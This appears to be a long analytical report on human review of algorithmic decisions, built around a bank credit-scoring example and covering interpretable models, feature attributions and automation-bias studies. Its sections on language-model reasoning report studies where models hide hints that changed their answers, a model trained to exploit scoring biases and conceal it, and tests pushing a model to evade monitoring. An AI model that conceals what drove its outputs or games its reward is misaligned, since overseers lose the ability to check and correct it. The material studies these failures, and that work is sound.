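Suppose two credit models both return 23% for the same applicant, one mainly because of her postcode and the other because of her debts. The reviewer sees the same file and number in both cases, and he writes the same note about her repayments. Nobody could tell from that note which model the bank had used or why it returned 23%. A reviewer who did not see what caused an output can therefore justify the final decision, but he cannot give the system's rationale. More care or experience would not help, because the file shows which facts would support a refusal, not which facts affected the system. If the system gives him a faithful explanation, he can pass on its rationale, but that rationale comes from the explanation rather than from his review.

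A defender of human review can reply that the applicant may not need the system's rationale. If the reviewer decided the case afresh, the 23% did not affect the refusal, and his note about the repayments gives the real reason for it. She can then contest that reason or ask for a smaller loan, and the postcode no longer matters to her case.

This is a good reply, but only if the recommendation made no difference. The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on a similar idea in *State v. Loomis* (2016), which concerned COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court allowed judges to consider the scores if they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because it found that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if judges would always have reached the same outcome without it, since it can improve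 sentences only by changing some of them. He also cites evidence that algorithmic advice changes how people decide without their noticing. A reviewer may therefore be sincere but wrong when he says that he would have refused the loan anyway.

The bank could make the reply more convincing by having the reviewer decide before he sees the system's output. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) discusses this approach, because people who first see a high risk score pay more attention to information that fits it. If the reviewer records his refusal and his reasons before he sees the 23%, he cannot have invented those reasons to defend the recommendation. However, the bank then has to pay for a complete human decision on every file, and the system matters only where it disagrees with the reviewer. If he first decides to approve the loan and changes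 his mind when he sees the 23%, the estimate has helped cause the refusal, and the applicant again needs the system's rationale.

### Correcting irregular results

Reviewers could make outcomes more reproducible by correcting outputs that depart from the bank's rules or from its treatment of similar cases. Suppose the system returns 14% for a file on Monday and 16% for an identical file on Thursday, on either side of the bank's 15% limit. A reviewer could make the two decisions match, but only if he knew about Monday's file, which a colleague may have handled. He would also have to judge files more consistently than the system does.

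Green identifies a conflict in what policies require of such a reviewer. Governments adopt algorithms to make decisions more consistent, then add people to make them more flexible. Suppose the reviewer approves a loan against the recommendation because the applicant has just moved to a better job. He may have corrected an error, but he has also made the bank's outcomes less reproducible unless his colleagues would do the same.

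### Leaving a record

Reviewers improve auditability if they write down at the time what they saw, what they decided and why. Some organisations require reasons only when the reviewer disagrees with the recommendation. Allegheny County, for example, has required a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. If the bank did this in a month with 200 recommendations and six overrides, an auditor would find reasons for the six overrides and 194 confirmations without any.

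Such a rule also makes agreement the easier choice. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must report each override may leave an output alone if they think they cannot explain their disagreement well. The bank could instead require reasons in all 200 cases, which would remove the imbalance but leave the reviewer less time to study the files. The reviewer might also resort to stock phrases.

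### What an effective reviewer needs

The four routes assume that the reviewer is capable of doing the job. Sterz and colleagues, who come from computer science, philosophy, law and psychology, start from the aim of reducing risk. On their account, a person's oversight is effective if and only if that person satisfies four conditions:

- *Causal power*, or power to intervene, means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. An override button does not provide it if the organisation ignores overrides by default.
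- *Epistemic access*, or access to information, means sufficient knowledge of the situation, including the risk and an action that would reduce it. It does not have to be perfect knowledge.
- *Self-control*, or agency, means that the person can choose any available course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- *Fitting intentions* mean that the person wants to reduce risks and gives suitable weight to other people's interests. A manager who must both prevent unfairness and hire only the highest-ranked candidates may have a conflict here.

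According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, so effective oversight amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A bank therefore cannot fairly hold a reviewer responsible for a bad refusal if he lacked the power or the information to prevent it. *Don't blame me* (2026) suggests that power and information are connected in overseers' minds. In its experiment, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had one. These feelings do not establish how much either group actually knew.

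A reviewer can meet all four conditions without making a decision explainable or auditable. For example, a reviewer who knows that the system overestimates the risk for people in new jobs may know enough to stop a wrong refusal, even if he doesn't know which inputs produced the 23% and writes nothing down.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds on these conditions in a framework for organisations. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce risks, and it judges oversight's effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. For monitoring to work, the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. In the loan case, a letter about the applicant's new job might never reach the reviewer, it might sit unread on page 30 of the file,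 or he might read it and miss its importance. To intervene, the overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a feasible action to take.

The framework has at least three layers of oversight. In *real-time* oversight, people correct or stop individual outputs, as the bank's reviewer does. In *systemic* oversight, people look for patterns across many cases, such as a cluster of refusals in one postcode, and may retrain or redesign the system. *Compliance* oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations.

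Gaube and colleagues also provide a template for documenting who monitors what, who may intervene and how they decide. When they applied it to a hiring system, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. Under the template, organisations should record the reasons for oversight decisions for later audits. These are the overseer's reasons, so an organisation could complete the template and still not know why its system recommended a refusal.

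### How many errors does review correct?

A wrong decision has to pass several stages before a reviewer corrects it, and some errors drop out at each one. As an illustration, suppose the bank now makes 1,000 decisions and sends only half of the files to reviewers. The system gets 50 of the 1,000 wrong, and 25 of those reach a reviewer. The reviewers detect 40% of them, which is 10, and override 80% of the ones they detect:

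50 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 8

Review corrects eight wrong decisions and leaves 42 in place. Twenty-five of those never reach a reviewer, 15 reach a reviewer who misses the error, and the other two stand even though the reviewer detects the error.

Giving reviewers more authority would help little in this example. If they overrode every error they detected, they would correct ten instead of eight. Either sending every file to review or doubling the detection rate would raise the number to 16. But if the same staff had to review twice as many files, they would have half as long for each, and their detection rate might fall.

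The calculation so far leaves out the correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn. Suppose half of the 950 correct decisions, or 475, also go to review. If reviewers overturn just eight of these, fewer than 2%, the bank ends up with 50 wrong decisions, the same number as without review. Counting the eight errors they correct, reviewers would override 16 of 500 decisions, or 3.2%, and managers could easily mistake that rate for a sign that review was working.

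Selecting files well could improve these results with less work than reviewing every file. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system decides alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set, and on certain tasks this restriction made the joint decisions more accurate. Restricting the choice would not help in the loan case, where there are only two possible answers, but the bank could review the files for which the set contains both. It would still miss cases in which the system is confident but wrong.

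### Twelve disputed assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, doubts that organisations can take any of these stages for granted. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) disputes twelve common assumptions about oversight. Two assumptions about the technology are that systems will operate in the conditions their designers expected and that they will hand unusual cases to a person. If the bank's system does not detect that an income record is unusual, it will not send the file to a reviewer.

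Seven concern how people and systems interact:

- Automation does not influence human judgement.
- A decision is not automated if a person supervises the system.
- Reviewers have the authority to decide.
- People and machines work better together.
- Reviewers have suitable means of overriding the system.
- Transparency and explanations improve oversight.
- Oversight can make up for the system's shortcomings.

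The EDPS illustrates the problem of overrides with a system that Poland's employment services used from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could formally change a job seeker's category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

The last three assumptions are that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it and have fitting intentions. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, many employees processed notices without reviewing them properly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy. The EDPS also cites an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from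 a system designed to be fair than from an unfair one, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. This matters to the loan applicant because her reviewer works for the bank.

Most of the EDPS's evidence is individual failures, which show that an assumption can be false but not how often it is. The report recommends enough time for each case, training on past system failures, second reviewers and regular external audits, rather than rejecting human oversight. In one of its examples, some X-ray screening software inserts images of fictional threats at unpredictable intervals and shows operators which ones they missed. The bank could likewise slip files with known errors into the reviewer's queue to measure the detection rate in the calculation above.

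### Justifying the system first

Green concludes that policymakers should stop relying on human oversight as a protection. Most research, he argues, finds that people cannot perform the oversight that policies require. He argues that these policies also do harm by making flawed systems look safe and shifting blame to the people who operate them. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, even though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the police leadership and the vendors responsible because they chose to introduce the system.

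He proposes *institutional oversight* in two stages. A government agency must first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and provide evidence that any human oversight it plans works. It must then publish this justification, and may not use the algorithm until the public has reviewed and approved it. The agency may not adopt the algorithm without good evidence that the oversight is effective and that the algorithm improves human decisions. Under this rule, the Polish employment services would have had to show, before the system sorted anyone, that their advisers could correct the categories.

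The evidence on reviewers is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators caught automated errors, and Green himself mentions an evaluation in which Allegheny County's staff overrode many of them. He also accepts that better training and design could improve oversight, though he says that by how much is an open empirical question. His proposal is reasonable even if many reviewers are effective, because it requires each agency to find out whether its own are.

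Green designed the proposal for governments, and a private bank does not normally seek public approval for its software. Financial regulators could demand similar evidence, and some have begun to doubt case-by-case review. In February 2026, *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that industry participants said traditional validation and controls were under strain as firms moved generative AI, and systems that act on their own, into core processes. In May, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026), executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, suggested that keeping overall accountability was more important.

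The law firm Freshfields reports that the FSB's sound practices for AI describe six forms of human oversight, including approval of every decision and intervention only in exceptional cases. Financial institutions should choose among them according to the importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use. The bank would therefore have to establish how explainable its credit system is before deciding how people should oversee it, rather than count on a reviewer to make its decisions explainable afterwards.

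## Can a reviewer find out why the system decided as it did?

How explainable the bank's credit system is depends on the kind of model it uses and how much of that model the bank can access. The model may be simple enough for the reviewer to read. If it isn't, he may get an analysis of which factors raised the estimate or, from a system built on a language model, a page of written reasoning. All of these can look equally informative, but some reflect what the system did far more faithfully than others.

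Any explanation a reviewer can use will leave something out. Rogha (2023), in *Explain to Decide*, recounts a distinction between understandable explanations and complete ones, which for a deep neural network would have to include every parameter and all the mathematics. The bank's reviewer needs far less, but he does need to know whether something irrelevant or unlawful raised the estimate.

### Models that people can read

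A readable model is its own explanation, so nobody has to ask whether the explanation matches the model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for using such models wherever a decision can seriously affect someone's life. One of her examples is a rival to COMPAS, the risk tool at issue in *State v. Loomis*. An algorithm called CORELS searched records from Broward County, Florida, for a short list of rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. The user applies the rules in order:

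1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, this list is about as accurate as COMPAS, which takes in more than 130 factors. CORELS keeps the list short by charging a price for length. It looks for the list that minimises

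share of training cases classified wrongly + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of one rule. If λ is 0.01, a further rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to earn its place.

Another of Rudin's examples applies the same principle in a scorecard that estimates the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. The card gives one point for at least two prior arrests and one for release between the ages of 18 and 24, subtracts one for release at 40 or later, and has two other items. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests and no other points scores 2, which means a risk of 73.1%. Anyone with the card can see that the same person released at 30 would have scored 1, for a risk of 50%.

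A reviewer can also see what a readable model leaves out. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current charge, and judges are supposed to add that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. If the bank used a points table, its reviewer would see that it has no row for a new job. He could then give weight to the employer's letter without worrying that he was counting it twice. Short models also reduce the chance of data-entry mistakes. Rudin calculates that if people mistype 1% of entries, more than half of 130-entry forms will contain a mistake. With three entries, about 3% would.

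COMPAS may not be complicated. According to Rudin, experts designed it by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could read the model if the company published it. If so, it is a closed box rather than an opaque one in the ISO/IEC terms, and judges lack an explanation only for commercial reasons.

Rudin objects to adding a separate explanation to an opaque model partly because the explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the model everywhere, it could replace the model. An explanatory model that agrees with the original in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the reviewer doesn't know which cases those are. Even when the two models agree, they may use different factors. ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may use age and criminal history,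 which correlate with race in such data, without using race at all.

This logic applies to explanations that imitate a whole model, but a local explanation can be exactly right even when the model is opaque. For example, the bank can run the model on the file without the two missed payments to check whether the estimate would have been 14%.

### The price in accuracy

Rudin disputes many developers' objection that readable models make more mistakes, which in lending would mean more bad loans or wrongful refusals. She calls the trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as income and payment history. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped the team far more, because it exposed errors in the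 data and false assumptions about their source. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, extends the claim to image recognition.

The wider evidence partly supports her. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a comparison in which simple models often reached more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones, though a large lender might still care about the difference. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes two further studies. In one, on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, opaque combinations of models were only slightly more accurate than readable models. The other, on public policy problems, found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

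*XNNTab* (2025), by contrast, presents a neural network that beat conventional readable models on nearly all of its datasets. The network's developers were testing their own method. They also describe the network as interpretable, so the result is stronger evidence against conventional readable models than against readability itself.

The results are mixed partly because factors can interact. A scorecard adds up a separate contribution from each factor, and so does the more flexible *generalised additive model*. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models perform worse on data where complicated combinations of factors dominate, though they remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets. Collections of decision trees generally beat deep neural networks on tabular data. The accurate alternative to the bank's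 scorecard might therefore be a collection of hundreds of small trees, which is hard to read as a whole even though each tree is easy to read.

The bank also can't look up which readable model will work best. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For classification, which includes predicting whether a borrower will default, it found no stable ranking, and the characteristics of a dataset did not reliably predict which method would perform best. This implies that a bank has to try several methods on its own data. Models built to have a sparse structure also took significantly longer to train. The comparison included no black-box models, so it doesn't measure what a bank would lose by choosing a readable model instead.

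Rudin proposes two policies. The stronger would prohibit a black box in certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. The weaker would only require whoever introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are at the same task. Even without a law, a bank can ask for those figures before it buys. Most credit data are of the kind on which readable models do well, so it seems fair to leave the burden of proof with the provider.

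### Dividing a score among the factors

If the bank keeps an opaque model, its reviewer will probably see a *feature attribution*, a list that assigns each factor a share of the result. A common tool for this is SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which adapts the economist Lloyd Shapley's method for dividing a joint gain fairly among the players of a game.

In a simplified example with illustrative numbers, a credit system gives each applicant a refusal score between 0 and 1. The score is 0.2 for someone with neither low income nor high debt, 0.5 with low income alone, 0.3 with high debt alone, and 0.9 with both. The applicant has both, so her score is 0.7 higher than it would be with neither. The method has to divide that 0.7 between income and debt.

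The difficulty is that each factor's effect depends on whether the other is already there. Low income adds 0.3 if it comes first, taking the score from 0.2 to 0.5. If high debt is already present, low income adds 0.6, from 0.3 to 0.9. Shapley's solution is to average over every order in which the factors could arrive. In general, factor *i* receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

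Here *n* is the number of factors, *S* is a set of factors that does not include *i*, and *v(S)* is the score when only the factors in *S* are present. The second bracket is the amount that *i* adds to that set. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *i*. The sum runs over every possible *S*, including the empty set. With two factors, each weight is one half:

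Income: ½ × (0.5 − 0.2) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.45

Debt: ½ × (0.3 − 0.2) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.25

The shares add up to 0.7, as the method guarantees. With 30 factors there are more than a billion sets to consider, so software usually estimates the values or uses shortcuts that work for a particular type of model.

These figures are correct, but they don't show whether paying off her debt would get the applicant the loan. A second system might give 0.2 with neither factor, 0.65 with low income alone, 0.45 with high debt alone and 0.9 with both. Income again receives 0.45 and debt 0.25, so the reviewer would see identical explanations. If the bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.6 and the applicant pays off her debt, the first system would give her 0.5 and recommend the loan, while the second would give her 0.65 and still recommend refusal. The first system reacts to the combination of low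 income and high debt, which an attribution to single factors doesn't show. A scorecard could show it in one extra row for applicants who have both. But 30 factors form 435 pairs, and a card with a row for each would be unreadable.

### Different explanations of the same score

The attribution also depends on what "without low income" means. A file has to contain some income, so the software replaces the applicant's figure with one from a reference, such as an average applicant or a sample of other customers. The table uses the first system and the same applicant throughout, and changes only the reference.

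| Comparison | Low income | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, against someone with neither factor | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Shapley values, against someone who also has high debt | 0.60 | 0 |
| Shapley values, against someone who also has low income | 0 | 0.40 |
| Effect of removing each factor alone from her file | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The arithmetic in every row is correct. Income explains the whole decision when the applicant is compared with other people in debt, but none of it when the comparison is with other people on low incomes. A bank could therefore choose a reference group that hides a factor it would rather not discuss, and a reviewer who sees only the finished bar chart would have no way to notice.

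*LIME* (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) creates many altered copies of the applicant's file, runs them through the system, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. That model's coefficients are the explanation. Because LIME usually draws its copies at random, two runs on the same file can produce somewhat different explanations.

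The size of the neighbourhood matters more. Suppose a system's score jumps from 0.3 to 0.9 when repayments exceed 40% of income and is constant on either side of that threshold. The applicant's repayments are 43% of her income. If the copies range from 41% to 45%, the score never changes and repayments appear to have no influence. If they range from 33% to 53%, repayments may appear to be the most important factor. Small differences between applicants can have a similar effect. With the narrower neighbourhood, LIME would show no influence for her but a strong one for an otherwise identical applicant at 41%, whose copies fall on both sides of the threshold. A reviewer who handled both files might suspect that the system treated the two women differently, although it applied the same rule to both.

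A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the file, usually the smallest available, that would reverse the result. In the simplified system with its limit of 0.6, the applicant would get the loan with either a higher income or less debt. The bank can verify each explanation with a single rerun, but it still has to choose which one to tell her. Rudin points out that the "minimal" change can differ from person to person. Reducing debt by $1,000 may take one applicant a month's savings and be out of reach for another. Rudin also doubts that counterfactuals help people who have to combine the system's output with information it never received. If the employer's letter promises a raise in six months, a reviewer who knows that $1,000 less debt would have been enough still doesn't know how far the raise should lower the estimated risk.

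For images, the explanation is often a *saliency map*, which highlights the areas that most affected the result. The map shows a radiologist where to look but not how the system interpreted that area. In Rudin's example, the map of the evidence that a picture shows a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map of the evidence that the same picture shows a flute.

The reviewer has no standard test for deciding between two conflicting explanations. Phillips and colleagues observed in 2021 that researchers had established measures for the accuracy of decisions but were still developing them for the accuracy of explanations. The bank can at least require every explanation to include its method, reference group and model version, since the numbers are hard to interpret without them.

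### Reasoning written by a language model

Suppose the bank replaces its credit model with a language model that reads the whole file, including any letters, and writes out its reasoning before it recommends refusal. This text, called a *chain of thought*, resembles the reasons a careful loan officer might give, so a reviewer may take it for the system's rationale.

A language model produces text one *token*, or piece of a word, at a time, computing each token from all the text before it. The written reasoning is output from this computation, not a log of it. The reasoning can influence the recommendation, because the model takes its own earlier text as input, but so can anything else in the file, whether or not the reasoning mentions it. Training that rewards correct answers does not by itself reward a full account of what produced them. If a branch employee has written "I would turn this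 one down" in the file, the remark could tip the recommendation even though the reasoning discusses only the applicant's debts.

Researchers test for such omissions by giving a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the answer changes to match the hint, they know that the hint mattered and can check whether the reasoning acknowledges it. Chen and colleagues did this in 2025 with six kinds of hint and two models from early that year. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when the answer changed to match the hint in their tests, the reasoning acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

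Young extended the design to 12 models with publicly available parameters. Each model answered 498 questions, from general knowledge to graduate-level science, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A model's training method and family predicted this rate better than its size did. A bank therefore cannot assume that a larger model's explanation will be more complete.

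How often the reasoning acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. The rate was only 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% for hints that relied on a model's tendency to agree with the user. The second result is a problem for human oversight because reviewers and branch staff are users too. If one of them types an opinion into the file, the system may return it as a recommendation that appears independent.

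These rates depend on who or what classifies the cases. In related work, Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A difference of a few points between two models therefore means little, but the gap between 40% and 90% is too large for the choice of method to explain.

How much a reviewer can find out also depends on what they are allowed to see. Many systems produce a long reasoning text before a shorter answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) analysed 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer, and searched both texts for references to it. Only the reasoning referred to the hint in 55.4% of cases, both texts did in 32.4%, neither did in 11.8%, and only the answer did in 0.5%. A reviewer who saw only the final answer would therefore have found no reference to the hint in about two-thirds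 of cases, compared with about one in eight for a reviewer who also saw the reasoning.

Young found a similar gap, with references to the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts and 28.6% of answers, but both studies tested 12 open-weight models, so they may not be independent. Both also relied on keywords for this comparison, which can show that a text refers to the hint but not that it admits to having followed it. Keyword counts therefore can't establish Young's suggestion that models recognise the influence and systematically suppress it.

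Exam questions with planted hints differ from loan files. The experiments show that a model's stated reasoning can omit a decisive cause, but not how often it does so when nobody has planted one. However, Young cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues that found frequent unfaithful reasoning without planted hints.

The reasoning can still be useful to the reviewer. Young mentions an argument by Baker and colleagues that it can remain informative even when it is not fully faithful. If the reasoning gives the applicant's monthly income as €2,000 and her payslip shows €3,000, he has found an error, whatever else the text leaves out. If it mentions her postcode, he has good grounds to investigate, but if it doesn't, he cannot conclude that the postcode played no part.

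Newer models may be harder to check by reading their reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well someone can detect problems in a model's behaviour by reading its reasoning, so it is related to faithfulness but not identical. OpenAI based the finding largely on tests in which it pushed the model to evade monitoring, and it also reported that Astra was better aligned overall. Even so, it concluded that auditors need methods other than reading the reasoning.

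Part of the concern is about Astra's use of *looped Transformers*, which pass their internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly and can therefore do more computation without writing anything down. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer follow the reasoning steps at all. The experts did not claim that the technique had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

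### Looking inside the model

Since the written reasoning may omit the cause of a decision, a reviewer could try examining the model's computation instead. Researchers have made progress on this, but mostly in finding what a model represents rather than why it made a particular decision.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the *Jacobian lens*. At each layer and each position in a text, a language model holds a long list of numbers, called an activation. The lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later. It does so with a matrix for each layer ℓ:

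J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The fraction describes how a small change in the activation *h* at layer ℓ and position *t* would change the final layer's activation at position *t′*, which is either the same position or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 sample texts. Researchers read an activation by multiplying it by this matrix and converting the result into a ranking of the words in the model's vocabulary.

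The rankings can reveal steps that never reach the output. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while it copied an unrelated sentence. The output contained only the sentence, but the rankings included "nine" at one stage of processing and "seven" at a later one. They also examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in its scoring and to hide that it was doing so. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top-ranked words even on unrelated questions, but never among those of an ordinary version of the model. A provider could use such a method to screen a model before selling it.

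The lens is less suited to explaining a single refusal. Suppose it ranks "address" highly just before the model recommends turning the applicant down. Because the matrix is an average over many texts, the ranking shows what such an activation generally leads the model to say, not how much the address contributed to this recommendation. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they traded exactness on any single text for a tool that works the same way on all of them.

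An investigator can get closer to the cause by experimenting on the activation. When Gurnee and colleagues prompted a model to think of a sport and name it, it output "Soccer". When they replaced the internal pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, it output "Rugby". Across many categories, such swaps put the substitute among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. In the loan case, an investigator could similarly suppress the pattern for "address" and check whether the recommendation changed. A change would be evidence that the pattern affected this particular decision.

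If it didn't change, the address might still have mattered. The lens finds only concepts named by a single token, and it lists words without showing how they relate, so "address" and "risk" could both appear with no link between them. The researchers cannot make sense of some of the rankings. Gurnee and colleagues call the patterns that the lens detects the J-space, and models do much of their processing outside it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says in its summary that the J-space is not involved in most of what a language model does, such as recalling simple facts. A system could mark down certain postcodes in the same automatic way. Gurnee and colleagues decline to claim that monitoring the J-space is enough to catch harmful behaviour.

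*Attribution graphs* come closer to what the reviewer wants. They trace which internal features led to a given output in a given context, so they can in principle follow a path from the postcode to the refusal. They take a lot of work, because researchers must first train a "dictionary" that breaks activations down into features, then work out what each feature means. Other methods describe an activation in free text, which is easier to read, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that the descriptions may include details with no basis in the activation. The reviewer would then have the same doubt he had about the written reasoning.

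### What the bank can reach

All these internal methods need the model's parameters and activations. Many deployers have neither because they use the model through a programming interface (API), which accepts a file and returns only an output. Even a bank with skilled staff cannot apply the Jacobian lens or build an attribution graph through such an interface.

A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own computers could use the lens. Hugging Face's article *J-Space* reproduces a small example of it on an open model. But findings about an open model don't carry over to a closed one. The lens also wouldn't work on the bank's original credit system, even with full access, because that network turns income and debts into an estimate of 23% and has no vocabulary to rank.

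| Method | Access it needs | What it can establish about one decision |
|---|---|---|
| Rule list or scorecard | The rules and the applicant's data | The whole calculation |
| Shapley values, LIME | Many runs on altered data | How the output responds to each factor, against a chosen comparison |
| Counterfactual | A few runs on altered data | That a particular change would have altered the output |
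| Written reasoning | The full reasoning text | Some of the considerations that may have affected the output |
| Jacobian lens | Parameters and activations | Which words an internal state makes more likely |
| Attribution graph | Parameters, activations and a trained dictionary | An approximate path from internal features to the output |

The bank can still use an API to change the inputs and compare the results, for example by removing the branch employee's remark, changing the postcode or correcting the income. This is often better evidence than anything the model writes about itself, because it tests the cause directly. The provider must still offer the same version of the model, however, and if outputs vary between runs, the bank has to repeat each test often enough to separate the effect of the change from chance. Testing 30 factors one at a time for 200 applicants takes 6,000 runs before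 any repeats, and it can miss effects that appear only when two factors change together.

The reviewer won't run the tests himself in the few minutes he has for each file. Specialists at the bank would have to run them beforehand and put the results on his screen. The provider, which has access to parameters that the bank can't see, could also run the tests and send the results with each recommendation. The bank would then rely on the company that sold it the system to report when it had used the wrong factors, unless the contract also let an independent tester repeat the tests.

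## Do explanations help reviewers catch wrong decisions?

Experiments with psychiatrists, radiologists, recruiters and bank staff give limited grounds for hoping that explanations will help reviewers catch more of a system's mistakes, although explanations do help under some conditions. In the bank's case, the explanation would be such test results, shown on the reviewer's screen so that he can see which factors raised the estimate to 23%.

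Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether explanations help reviewers catch wrong decisions. Suppose that 20 of 100 recommendations are wrong. Without explanations, a reviewer accepts 72 of the 80 right ones and corrects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so he decides 82 cases correctly. With explanations, he accepts 78 of the right ones but corrects only 4 of the wrong ones. He still decides 82 cases correctly, but he catches a fifth of the errors instead of half.

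*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines *overreliance* as agreeing with a wrong AI output and *underreliance* as rejecting a correct one. It reports that overreliance is more common in experiments. An explanation that only makes every recommendation more convincing will reduce underreliance but increase overreliance.

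### How far wrong advice misleads experts

An explanation has to overcome the influence of the wrong answer, which can be strong even among specialists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

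| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were right. Experience made a large difference only when the suggestions were wrong, and even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of those mammograms. Similarly, a bank might be unable to tell its best reviewer from its worst if it measured their accuracy only on files the system had assessed correctly.

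The experiment doesn't show how many of these mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared the results with readings done without AI.

A smaller experiment did make that comparison. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On some scans the AI marked a harmless structure as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false markings. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14. Very experienced readers stayed at 19, so the false markings appear not to have swayed them, though 30 readings per group is too few to be sure.

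AI can also mislead reviewers by missing something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on an experiment in which the AI wrongly indicated that some mammograms showed no cancer. The readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This suggests that part of the harm occurs before people weigh any evidence, because they search less thoroughly once they have an answer. If the bank's system recommends approval, its reviewer may never reach the page that shows a reason for concern.

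These problems predate recent AI. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites 2004 work by Alberdi and colleagues in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule wrong computer advice in 33% to 48% of cases.

### Four kinds of explanation for antidepressants

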